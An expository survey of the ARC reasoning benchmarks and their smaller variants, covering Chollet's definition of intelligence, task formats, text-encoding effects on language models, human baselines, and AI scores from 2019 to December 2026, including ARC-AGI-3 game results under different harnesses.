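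*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) compared learning from examples in the input with ordinary learning through changes to the weights. In one task, each coloured animal has a place on a 5-by-5 grid, where its colour determines one coordinate and its species the other. The learner sees 9 of the 25 combinations. A network that could learn only by changing its weights mastered these examples but did badly on the other 16 combinations. A network first trained on many related tasks could work out the new combinations from the examples in its input, as could existing large language models.

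The order of the examples also affected people. In the original experiment, 47 of 58 participants generalised correctly when related examples came together, compared with 36 of 60 when they were mixed. The practised network and the language models also did better when related examples came together. This makes it harder to treat every effect of order as a sign that a network is unlike a person, though it does not explain why one colour should be harder than another.

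Researchers have also taken the method beyond word commands. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) applies meta-learning for compositionality to abstract spatial reasoning.

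## ARC and its smaller versions

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) contains no words. François Chollet, then at Google, built it to accompany an argument about how to compare machines with people, and most of its rules follow from that argument.

### Skill that a developer can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet objected that AI researchers mostly measured skill at tasks they knew in advance. His main example was chess. In the 1970s many people thought that a program that could beat the best players would need general abilities such as planning and learning, because human players need them. IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 without those abilities, and what its builders had learned was useful only for similar board games.

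According to Chollet, a developer can give a program skill at a known task by writing knowledge of the task into it, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by adding training data. A program that stored every situation it met with a good response, and handled each new situation by looking up the most similar stored one, would hardly generalise at all. Yet with unlimited practice data it could master any video game. OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players at the game Dota 2, but within days of it being opened to the public, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

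Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, within a stated scope of tasks, discounts bought skill by taking three things into account:

- **Priors** are what the system knows before it starts. If two systems reach the same skill after the same practice, the one that began with less knowledge is the more intelligent.
- **Experience** is the practice it gets. If two systems begin with the same knowledge, the one that needs less practice is the more intelligent.
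- **Generalisation difficulty** is how far the test goes beyond what practice prepares the system for. If a system always chose the simplest program that fits its practice cases, it could do well only on tasks where this difficulty is zero.

A test built on this definition needs tasks that are new to both the system and its developers. Otherwise the developers could solve the tasks themselves and write the solutions into the program, and the test would measure their intelligence rather than the system's.

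ARC's score is the share of tasks solved, and the benchmark doesn't calculate any of these quantities. A person and a model that trained on much of the web therefore get the same score for the same answers. Chollet listed among ARC's weaknesses that it doesn't measure generalisation difficulty. The benchmark controls for experience mainly by keeping its test tasks unfamiliar, so it works only as long as they stay unfamiliar.

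### What the solver is assumed to know

A fair comparison also needs a common starting point. Chollet took his from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology which holds that people are born with a few basic assumptions about the world. ARC uses four kinds:

- **Objects:** neighbouring cells or cells of one colour form a thing, which continues to exist when something covers part of it. Objects affect each other by contact, so a shape may slide until it touches another.
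- **Goals:** ARC has no moving pictures, but a solver can often treat the two grids as the start and end of a purposeful action, such as finding the shortest way through a maze.
- **Number:** the solver may have to count shapes, sort them by size or find the most common one. Quantities stay below about ten.
- **Basic geometry:** this includes lines, symmetry, rotation, scaling, copying, and being inside or outside something.

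The tasks avoid anything that people have to be taught, including language, arrows, and pictures of cats or dogs. Of the four kinds of knowledge that ARC assumes, knowledge of goals matters least. Chollet thought a solver might manage without it, and Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) count only the other three in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*. Psychologists have not settled which knowledge is innate, and Chollet acknowledged that ARC might not capture it correctly.

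### The original tasks

The original corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 tasks in three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 400 | everyone |
| Public evaluation | 400 | everyone |
| Private evaluation | 200 | only the organisers |

Some papers give a total of 900 tasks. In *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, for example, Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024) count 100 private tasks. Moskvichev and colleagues explain that 200 were held back and that a 2020 Kaggle competition used 100 of them.

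An ARC task has 3.3 seen examples on average and usually one unseen example. Each grid can be from 1 to 30 cells high and wide, with a median of 9 by 10, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver must produce the whole output grid, including its size. It gets three attempts at each unseen example and learns only whether each attempt was right. An attempt is right only if every cell is correct. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee put the number of possible answers at 10⁹⁰⁰, which is the number of ways to colour a 30-by-30 grid, so random guessing has almost no chance of succeeding.

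Most ARC tasks have a single unseen example, so raw accuracy and task accuracy are almost the same. A solver with a wrong rule that happens to work on that example gets full credit, whereas MiniSCAN would have tested the rule on nine more commands.

*ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) reports that making and checking the examples by hand took several months. Chollet avoided generating most tasks with a program because a solver could then succeed by working out the generator, which would presumably be quite simple. He also wanted tasks that would be hard to turn into endless practice material. The training set is optional. Developers can use it to check their systems, and people can use it to see what the puzzles look like, but no test task is supposed to depend on it.

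### From coloured cells to text

Language models receive ARC's colours as integers, which come from the benchmark's data files. These files store each colour as a digit from 0 to 9, and the web page for human solvers displays the digits as coloured squares (Ferré, 2021, *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge*).

One of the easiest ARC tasks has the rule "move the coloured object down one row". Its first seen example is a 3-by-3 grid with a blue bar along the top. The table shows this example, followed by an invented unseen one. Black is 0, blue is 1 and red is 2, and a slash marks the start of a new line:

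| | As a picture | As text |
|---|---|---|
| Seen input | blue bar across the top row | 1 1 1 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 |
| Seen output | blue bar across the middle row | 0 0 0 / 1 1 1 / 0 0 0 |
| Unseen input | red bar in the left column, top two cells | 2 0 0 / 2 0 0 / 0 0 0 |
| Correct output | red bar in the left column, bottom two cells | 0 0 0 / 2 0 0 / 2 0 0 |

In the text, the blue bar appears as three consecutive 1s, while the red bar has two 0s between one cell and the next. The cell in row *r* and column *c* of a grid with *w* columns is number (*r* − 1) × *w* + *c* in the text, so the cell below it comes *w* places later, or 30 places on the widest ARC grids. To recognize a vertical line, a model has to detect that the same digit recurs every *w* places.

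*LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* measured the effect by making horizontal and vertical variants of three ARC tasks, 50 of each. The vertical variants were the horizontal ones turned by 90 degrees, so the reasoning was the same. In a further test, a separate program found the objects first and gave GPT-4 a list of them, with their colours and positions, instead of the grid. GPT-4's scores out of 50 were:

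| Task | Grid, horizontal | Grid, vertical | Object list, horizontal | Object list, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | 46 | 1 | 48 | 49 |
| Move | 12 | 0 | 21 | 20 |
| Pile | 32 | 0 | 42 | 37 |

The object list removed nearly all of the difference between the two directions, which is good evidence that the layout of the text had caused it. The rise in the horizontal scores is harder to interpret because, for each task, the researchers divided the grid into objects in the way the program had found best for solving it, so the list also gave GPT-4 a hint about what mattered.

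Punctuation also affected the results. On 50 easy ARC tasks, GPT-4 solved 5 when the digits ran together, 11 when a vertical bar separated them, and 12 when the grid used colour names and commas. One likely reason is that a model reads text in tokens, and the tokens in an unbroken run of digits may not match the cells. A score on text-based ARC therefore depends on both the model and how the grid is written.

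### Three ways to simplify ARC

Researchers have made ARC easier to study by shrinking the grid, by reducing it to a line, or by using simpler and better-organised ideas:

| Version | Grid | Tasks | What it is meant to isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniARC (2022) | 5 by 5 | 149 | rule-finding without large or changing grids |
| 1D-ARC (2023) | one row | 900 | rule-finding without a second dimension |
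| ConceptARC (2023) | varies | 160 | understanding of one concept across many tasks |

To create **MiniARC**, Kim et al. invited 25 colleagues to a two-day event. The participants spent two hours solving ARC puzzles and four hours inventing new ones, each with at least four solved pairs and a clear, unique solution. Organisers checked every puzzle before accepting it. Kim et al. chose 5 by 5 grids because an odd width provides a central cell, a square keeps its outline when rotated, and rotations were hard to tell from reflections on smaller grids. They report about 150 puzzles, while *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* reports 149. Qiu et al. used 130 of them after filtering.

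The puzzles fall into six groups: movement, colour, objects, number, geometry and common sense. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (Barber, Young and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a puzzle in which objects in odd-numbered columns move down and those in even-numbered columns move up. The common-sense group includes mazes, a Tetris-like puzzle, and raindrops falling into a container. These puzzles depart somewhat from Chollet's principle, because someone who has played Tetris has an advantage unrelated to innate knowledge.

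**1D-ARC** comes from the same study as the rotated grids. The researchers picked an ARC task, worked out its rule and the core knowledge it needed, and wrote a program that generates one-row tasks with the same rule. They did this for 18 rules, such as moving a block, filling a gap or recolouring blocks by size, and generated 50 tasks for each. Because each grid has only one row, every object is an unbroken run in the text.

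GPT-4 solved 33 of the 50 tasks that required moving a block by one cell, but only 13 when the distance was two cells. Writing a single row as text does not break up its objects, so the layout of the text cannot explain these failures and was only part of GPT-4's problem on ARC. However, a single row has no rotations or shapes enclosed on every side. Anyone with the generator can also produce unlimited practice tasks, which Chollet had wanted to prevent.

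**ConceptARC** simplifies the ideas in ARC's tasks rather than the grid. Moskvichev and colleagues argued that many ARC tasks are hard even for people, so machines might make real progress that the scores would not show. They also argued that solving one counting task does not show that a solver can count, because some other strategy may have worked. They chose 16 concepts, including "inside and outside", "count" and "order", and made ten tasks for each by hand. Each task has three unseen examples, for a total of 480.

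Three of the tasks on sameness show how much tasks within one concept can vary. In one, the solver keeps only the objects that have the same shape. In another, it keeps the lines that run in the same direction. In the third, a grey line divides the grid in two, and the solver copies both halves if they are identical but only the left half if they are not. A program that compares shapes would solve the first task but fail the other two.

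### Generating ConceptARC tasks by program

Moskvichev and colleagues doubted that anyone could automatically generate interesting variations on a concept without first building a system that understood it. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, built a generator for all 16 concepts. It combines a layout, a selector and an action. For example, the layout might be a hollow yellow rectangle with red markers in and around it. If the selector picks the markers inside the rectangle and the action recolours them green, the task is about inside and outside. If the selector picks the markers above some object instead, the task is about above and below.

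They used this generator to make 1,600 new tasks, 100 for each concept, and checked them all by hand. They corrected 6.2% because the rule was inconsistent or the examples left it ambiguous. An independent annotator identified the intended concept in 96.75% of the tasks. The program doesn't need to understand the concepts, because the people who wrote its parts already did. Chollet's worry about generators still applies, because every task combines parts from a fixed stock, and a developer could train a system on those parts.

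The new tasks have ten unseen examples each, which gives a much better check on whether a solver has found the rule. The best model Mondorf and colleagues tested, Qwen3.5-27B, answered 63.5% of the unseen examples correctly, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the tasks. If successes had been independent, a model with 63.5% accuracy would have completed only about 1% of the tasks, so the correct answers were heavily concentrated in certain tasks. All the models were open and fairly small by the standards of late 2026.

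Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations of the tasks. These clustered more by what happens to the objects, such as moving, removing or recolouring, than by ConceptARC's concepts. Two tasks about moving objects could be close together even when only one belonged to the "inside and outside" group. The models may therefore group the puzzles differently from ConceptARC's designers.

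### What a smaller grid changes

Besides shortening the prompt, small grids give a model fewer objects to track and shorter outputs, with fewer chances for copying errors. They also make it easier for a wrong rule to fit. Barber and colleagues describe a puzzle in which a red square in the top left corner moves two cells to the right. On a grid five cells wide, the rule could be "move two cells to the right", "move to the middle column" or "stop two cells from the right edge". On a grid 30 cells wide, these rules would put the square in three different places.

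A rule that chose the column at random would be right one time in five on a row of five cells, so it would fit three examples one time in 125. On a row of 30 cells, it would fit all three one time in 27,000. This is only a rough guide because real candidate rules are not random, but more of them will fit the examples by accident on a small grid. The designer can compensate by choosing examples that rule out the most likely alternatives, as Lake and colleagues did for MiniSCAN.

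Some MiniARC tasks depend on matching a particular shape. For instance, a rule might turn a cross red and a square blue. The solver has to learn these pairings from a few examples and cannot use them to work out what to do with a shape that did not appear there. Such tasks are legitimate puzzles, but they test pattern recognition more than the ability to find a rule that extends to new cases.

ARC puzzles are still visual when the grid is smaller. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning*, gave MiniARC to four language models as nested lists of numbers. No model solved more than about one task in eight when it could propose eight rules per task. Lee, Koh and colleagues attribute the low scores largely to the tasks requiring visual knowledge that language models cannot be expected to have.

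### How well people do

Chollet had little evidence that people can solve ARC. Three people with high IQs worked separately, and each task was solved by at least one of them. This shows that each task is solvable by people, but it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary person would succeed. He also reported that most tasks seemed solvable on the first try without practice, and hoped to collect proper data later. In 2023, Moskvichev and colleagues knew of no large published study of how people perform on ARC. H-ARC, a later dataset described by Mondorf and colleagues, contains attempts from about 1,700 people.

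For ConceptARC, Moskvichev and colleagues recruited 482 people online and kept the data from 415. Most participants worked on 17 tasks, including two for training and three very simple attention checks. They saw the grids as pictures and had three attempts at each task. Nearly every unseen example was given to at least eight people.

*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that people averaged 91% accuracy. Their scores ranged from 83% for "order" to 97% for "clean up", in which the solver removes stray cells. Such consistently high scores across 16 concepts suggest that people understood the concepts and didn't just solve a few examples by luck. The program that had won the 2020 ARC competition scored 52% on the same examples.

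Excluding 67 people raised the average somewhat. Of these, 55 had given empty or meaningless explanations of their solutions, and 12 had failed at least two attention checks. If all 67 had been included and had failed every task, the average would have been about 78%, still far above the machine scores of 2023.

The 91% is a measure of raw accuracy. Each participant saw only one of the three unseen examples in a task, so the study could not measure how often one person gets a whole task right. The tasks were also designed to be easy for people, so the figure should not be used as a human score for ARC-AGI-1. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) notes that people saw only pictures, even where the models they are compared with received text.

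### A test without words

People also find common structure in stories, arguments, social situations and mathematics, none of which ARC tests. A solver could do well on ARC without being able to see what two fables have in common, so ARC doesn't test some of what people mean by abstraction.

Chollet deliberately left language out of ARC so that he could compare people and machines without giving an advantage to those that had learned more. His definition ties intelligence to a stated scope of tasks, but he also suggested that a system able to solve ARC at a human level could learn a wide range of other human tasks from a few demonstrations. He reasoned that people who do well on similar puzzles tend to do well at other mental tasks. This correlation may not hold for machines, as his own chess example shows, since a person who plays like Deep Blue would certainly have other abilities that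 Deep Blue lacks. Chollet called the suggestion "highly speculative" and listed the lack of evidence for it among ARC's weaknesses.

Reasoning about unfamiliar material can also be tested without pictures. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) asks models to write, check and repair proofs in a bare logical notation, where remembered facts are of little use. OpenAI's o4-mini had scored about 22% on a set of hard competition mathematics, slightly above the 19% of an average team of human mathematicians, but it was consistently in the bottom half of 24 models on the proof tasks. A model can therefore do well on one test of formal reasoning and poorly on another. The proof tasks and ARC cannot replace each other, because the proofs test deduction from given premises while ARC tests induction from examples.

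The grid format also makes ARC easier for people, who see objects without effort, than for a language model that has to reconstruct them from digits. Chollet wrote that a system with fewer of the assumed priors should be considered at a disadvantage. A low score may therefore mean that a system learns inefficiently, or only that it started without the knowledge of objects and space that the test assumes.

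## ARC scores from 2019 to 2026

AI systems took five years to pass 85% on ARC-AGI-1, the original set of grid puzzles. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games released in March 2026, the best score rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in six months. Most of these figures come from ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop. It runs a yearly contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, and tests commercial models.

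ARC Prize divides the 200 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks into two halves. It runs contest programs on the private half without internet access. It tests commercial models on the semi-private half, because a company running a model on its own servers could keep a copy of the puzzles. Solvers now have two attempts at each unseen example instead of the original three.

### Program search and early language models

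The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved 20% of the private tasks by brute-force program search. Such a system has a library of hand-written grid operations, such as rotating, cropping and recolouring. It tries combinations of them, keeps any that reproduce every seen example, and applies those to the unseen input. With a library of 100 operations, the number of possible combinations grows from 10,000 with two steps to 100 million with four.

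Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) later reviewed all the entries and reported in *ARC Prize 2024* that 49% of the private tasks had been solved by at least one team, always with some form of brute-force search. They concluded that a large part of ARC-AGI-1 was too easy to solve this way to be very informative about intelligence.

Neural networks did far worse. None scored above 1% in the 2020 contest, and GPT-3 scored 0% on the public evaluation tasks under direct prompting. In 2024, GPT-4o reached 5% on the semi-private set. Chollet and his co-authors took this as a sign that larger models stored more patterns but did not get better at unfamiliar tasks.

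The same GPT-4o did much better as part of a search. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 43% on the semi-private set for Ryan Greenblatt in June 2024. Greenblatt had the model write thousands of Python programs for each task, ran them on the seen examples, and asked the model to debug the most promising ones. This is hypothesis refinement on a very large scale. As with Nye and colleagues' system for MiniSCAN, most of the gain came from checking written rules against the examples. The search took a lot of computation, and Chollet and colleagues estimated that it would need about 100 million programs per task to reach 85%.

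### Training on a task's own examples

The 2024 contest brought a different method, test-time training, which changes a model's weights during the test. A task's few solved examples are not enough for ordinary fine-tuning, so the method has to make more. A typical system works like this:

1. Before the test, the team trains a language model on a large stock of ARC-like puzzles. One public collection has 400,000 of them.
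2. When a test task arrives, the software turns its seen examples into practice questions. With three solved pairs, it can hide the output of one and ask the model to predict it from the other two, which gives three questions.
3. The software makes altered copies by rotating or reflecting all the grids in a question, or by swapping colours throughout. A rule such as "everything falls down" may become "everything falls left", but it stays consistent within each copy. The eight orientations of a square turn three questions into 24.
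4. A short round of training on these questions adjusts the weights to this one task.
5. The adjusted model predicts the unseen output directly, without writing down a rule. The contest's winning team, the ARChitects, compared the model's answers across altered copies and preferred those that stayed the same.
6. The system goes back to the original weights for the next task.

MindsAI pioneered test-time training on ARC in 2023, when it scored 33%. In 2024 it reached 55.5% on the private set but did not release its code, so the prize went to the ARChitects with 53.5%. No system that predicted grids directly with fixed weights scored above 11%, which is good evidence that test-time training raised the scores.

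The best teams combined test-time training with written programs. Each approach alone solved only about 40% of the tasks, but the two tended to solve different ones.

Chollet and colleagues describe test-time training as recombining what a model already knows into a solver for a new task. That fits Chollet's idea of intelligence better than recall does, but the method's first step depends on the kind of unlimited practice material he had tried to rule out.

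Contest entries could use about $10 worth of computing, while a second leaderboard allowed up to $10,000. The top scores were nearly the same, at 55.5% and 53.6% respectively. The organisers thought this meant that massive computing power might not be necessary.

### OpenAI's o3

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced results for a preview of o3, a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these figures for the semi-private set:

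| Answers sampled per task | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

The second run used 172 times as much compute and scored 12 percentage points higher, with the model producing about 57 million tokens per task. The preview never had a public price, so the costs are estimates based on similar models. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives much higher figures of $200 and $20,000. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task.

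Weeks before o3's result, Chollet and his co-authors had argued that because no one had solved ARC-AGI-1 during a five-month contest with large prizes, there was strong evidence that no solution existed yet. o3 passed the 85% target, though it did not meet the contest's requirements of a small budget and public code.

Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough. In his view, earlier models could only retrieve and apply stored procedures, whereas o3 could assemble new ones by searching through possible chains of reasoning. He acknowledged that he was speculating about how o3 worked. He did not consider o3 a general intelligence, since even the expensive version failed about 9% of the public tasks, including some that are easy for people.

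Critics pointed out that OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public ARC training tasks, and ARC Prize had no version without that training for comparison. OpenAI staff replied that the tasks were a tiny part of a general model's training data. The rules allow training on the public tasks, but some of the improvement over GPT-4o's 5% may have come from familiarity with the format. Outsiders could not settle the matter by testing the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, because it was a different version.

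### Small networks without language

In 2025, several researchers did well on ARC-AGI-1 with networks trained without any text. The best known of these networks is Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 with 7 million weights, 25,000 times fewer than GPT-3.

TRM stores the puzzle *x*, its current answer *y*, and numerical working notes *z*. It updates *z* several times using *x*, *y* and the previous *z*, then uses *z* to update *y*. It repeats this cycle up to 16 times, so it can correct mistakes in its earlier answers. An ordinary network of this size would have to produce the grid in a single pass. TRM is a simplified version of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which had 27 million weights and scored 2% on ARC-AGI-2.

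CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Andrew Gu, is smaller still, with 76,000 weights. It starts with a random network for each puzzle and trains it only on that puzzle. The method assumes that the best explanation of some data is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down, counting both the explanation and the corrections it needs. If every output in a puzzle is the input turned by 90 degrees, a network that has learned this rule needs far fewer bits than one that stores every cell. The network fills in the missing output as part of the same compact description. CompressARC takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming graphics card and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set.

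Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half and matched TRM's score on the public evaluation tasks (*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*). It was trained on the public training tasks and the seen examples of the test tasks, with the answers to the unseen examples hidden.

These results show that nearly half of ARC-AGI-1 can be solved without language or knowledge from the web. But they aren't evidence that the networks learn as efficiently as people, because all of the networks except CompressARC were trained on many ARC puzzles. The low scores on ARC-AGI-2 also suggest that the networks mostly solved the simpler tasks.

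### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The format is unchanged, but the tasks need longer reasoning. A solver may have to apply several rules in sequence, or work out what a symbol in the grid stands for. People take about 300 seconds per task on average, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. More than 400 untrained people tried the candidate tasks, and ARC Prize kept only those that at least two people had solved. ARC Prize therefore describes the set as 100% solvable by people, though this does not mean that people score 100% on average.

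Contest programs had 12 hours on four graphics processors to attempt 240 new tasks, and the grand prize required 85% on the private half. NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, won the 2025 contest with a score of 24.0%. It had generated many artificial puzzles and used test-time training.

Commercial models scored higher but cost more. Chollet and colleagues verified a score of 31% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro at $0.81 per task. The company Poetiq then built a harness (software that controls a model's inputs, memory and available actions) that had Gemini repeatedly check and revise its solutions. The score rose to 54% and the cost to $31 per task.

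| System | Date | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved written instructions (Jeremy Berman) | September 2025 | 29.4% | about $30 |
| NVARC | November 2025 | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | late 2025 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | late 2025 | 54% | $31 |
| Several models combined | by March 2026 | 72.9% | $38.90 |
| Yi-Chia Chen, contest winner | December 2026 | 91.25% | see below |

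The fifth row comes from the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), which also reports 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for the same system. The last row is the newest verified result. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private tasks, and that all their code is public and runs offline.

Accounts of the contest do not include Chen's cost per task, but the hardware limits allow a rough estimate. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another system in the same contest, which scored 87.2% on the public leaderboard with four processors in 12 hours. NVARC had the same allowance in 2025 and cost $0.20 per task. At similar prices, the 2026 systems would also have cost cents per task, excluding what others had spent on training the underlying models.

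In January 2026, Chollet and his co-authors wrote that high accuracy on these puzzles required only more engineering, but that high accuracy at low cost required new science. The contest results are evidence against the claim about low cost. Frieder's system uses an open language model with 176 billion weights, compressed to fit the contest hardware. Several copies of the model write and test programs separately, and another stage reviews their solutions. Frieder attributes the score to the combination of many such choices rather than to one decisive idea.

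Other approaches also improved. Faisal reports 35.7% on the public leaderboard for a network with 76 million weights trained from scratch. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program search with no neural network. It scored 13.3% on the public evaluation tasks at a cost of a small fraction of a cent per task. Combined with NVARC's system, it reached 31.5% on the contest leaderboard, so the two kinds of solver still complemented each other.

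ARC Prize had by then begun to doubt what high scores on the grid puzzles meant. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model called the number 3 green and 6 magenta. ARC usually uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Chollet and colleagues inferred that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC data. The private tasks were still secret, but a model trained on enough similar puzzles might need little new reasoning to solve them. The researchers could not say how much this training had helped.

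### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the solved examples with games. The solver sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody tells the solver what the keys do or how to win, so it has to find out by trying things, as in the blicket games where models choose their own trials.

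Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers, and conventions such as green for "go". They also rejected levels that a random player would win more than once in 10,000 tries. The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different, so that practice on the public set helps less.

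The score depends on how many actions the solver needs. Thinking is free, and only moves in the game count. ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines the score for a level as

(*h* / *a*)²

where *a* is the solver's number of actions and *h* is the human baseline. A solver that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%, at which point the test cuts it off. Beating the baseline earns slightly more than full marks for that level. Later levels weigh more: in a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15. An unfinished level scores zero.

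Suppose a solver matches the baseline on level 1, takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3, and gets stuck on level 4. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 15%, even though it finished three of the five levels.

To set the human baseline, ARC Prize invited 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. Because this excludes people who gave up, a score of 100% corresponds to a typical successful player, and the average participant would score lower. On the last levels of hard games, the median may be based on only a few people.

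At launch, the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, GPT-5.4 scored 0.2% and Grok 4.20 scored 0.1%.

### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

The next models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18% respectively. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, staff had coding agents compare 160 recorded games with a correct strategy for each, then checked the findings by hand. They found three recurring problems.

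Most often, a model identified what a key did but not what it was for. In one game, the player has to copy a picture by turning a container and dipping it in paint. Opus had seen both actions by its sixth move but never combined them into a plan.

The models also misidentified the games as well-known ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout and wasted its moves testing that idea.

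Winning a level did not always help Opus with the next one. In another game, it finished the first level in 37 actions despite wrongly interpreting a click as teleporting its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake did not matter. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus repeated the misinterpretation and never recovered.

The two models failed in different ways. Opus quickly settled on a theory and acted on it, much like the models with confirmation bias in the blicket games. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and sometimes named the right one, but did not commit to it. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the official test did not show GPT-5.5's reasoning, and ARC Prize had to record it in a separate run with different settings.

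### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had raised the best semi-private score to 7.8%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called this "scandalous" for a model so good at mathematics and programming. OpenAI blamed the test setup, reporting in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the model's score tripled when it kept its earlier reasoning and could condense long conversations. In the painting game, it solved all six levels instead of one.

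In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model's visible reply carries over to the next turn but its hidden reasoning does not, so the model has to write down anything it will need later. ARC Prize chose this simple setup because special harnesses can hide how little a model understands. In early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

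In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had already reported a score of about 99% on the 25 public games. Their harness had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against everything seen so far, and plan with it. They also used a second model to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better result. Other builders reported similar scores on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones and can be studied in advance.

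In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in two ways. One used the standard harness. The other, called the Provider Adapter, used OpenAI's own features for keeping hidden reasoning and condensing long conversations, with nothing specific to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and total costs for six levels of reasoning effort:

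| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Both columns show the same model on the same games. Astra could learn almost every game when it kept its reasoning, so the points it lost under the standard harness reflect how well it kept track of its discoveries in notes, not how hard the rules were to discover. The gain in the top row is a little surprising, because a model with reasoning switched off should have little hidden reasoning to keep. That gain presumably came mostly from the model having more of the earlier conversation.

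The Provider Adapter gives a fairer comparison with the human players, who also remembered their earlier thoughts from one move to the next. The standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, which makes it fairer for comparing models with each other. ARC Prize still holds that a general intelligence should be able to cope with those conditions, but it now publishes both scores. The harness explains only part of the progress, since under standard conditions Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 had two months earlier.

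With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI system that could finish the games would need many more moves than people to explore them, and it acknowledged that this hypothesis had failed. Once a model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as people or better.

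This efficiency refers only to the number of moves. Astra had no limit on its thinking time between moves, and its run cost about $315 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game they tried.

Astra's notes suggest that it had built a model of each game. It invented a shorthand for objects, positions and planned moves, such as "retract10 to2" for shortening one of the mechanisms. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver and later added rules for combat and moving guards. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had failed to make these steps from observation to plan.

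OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the benchmark as saturated. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and said that Astra had met the challenge of learning unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was a general intelligence, because the games, unlike most of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals.

### Results in December 2026

Faisal reports these newer ARC-AGI-3 scores:

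| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
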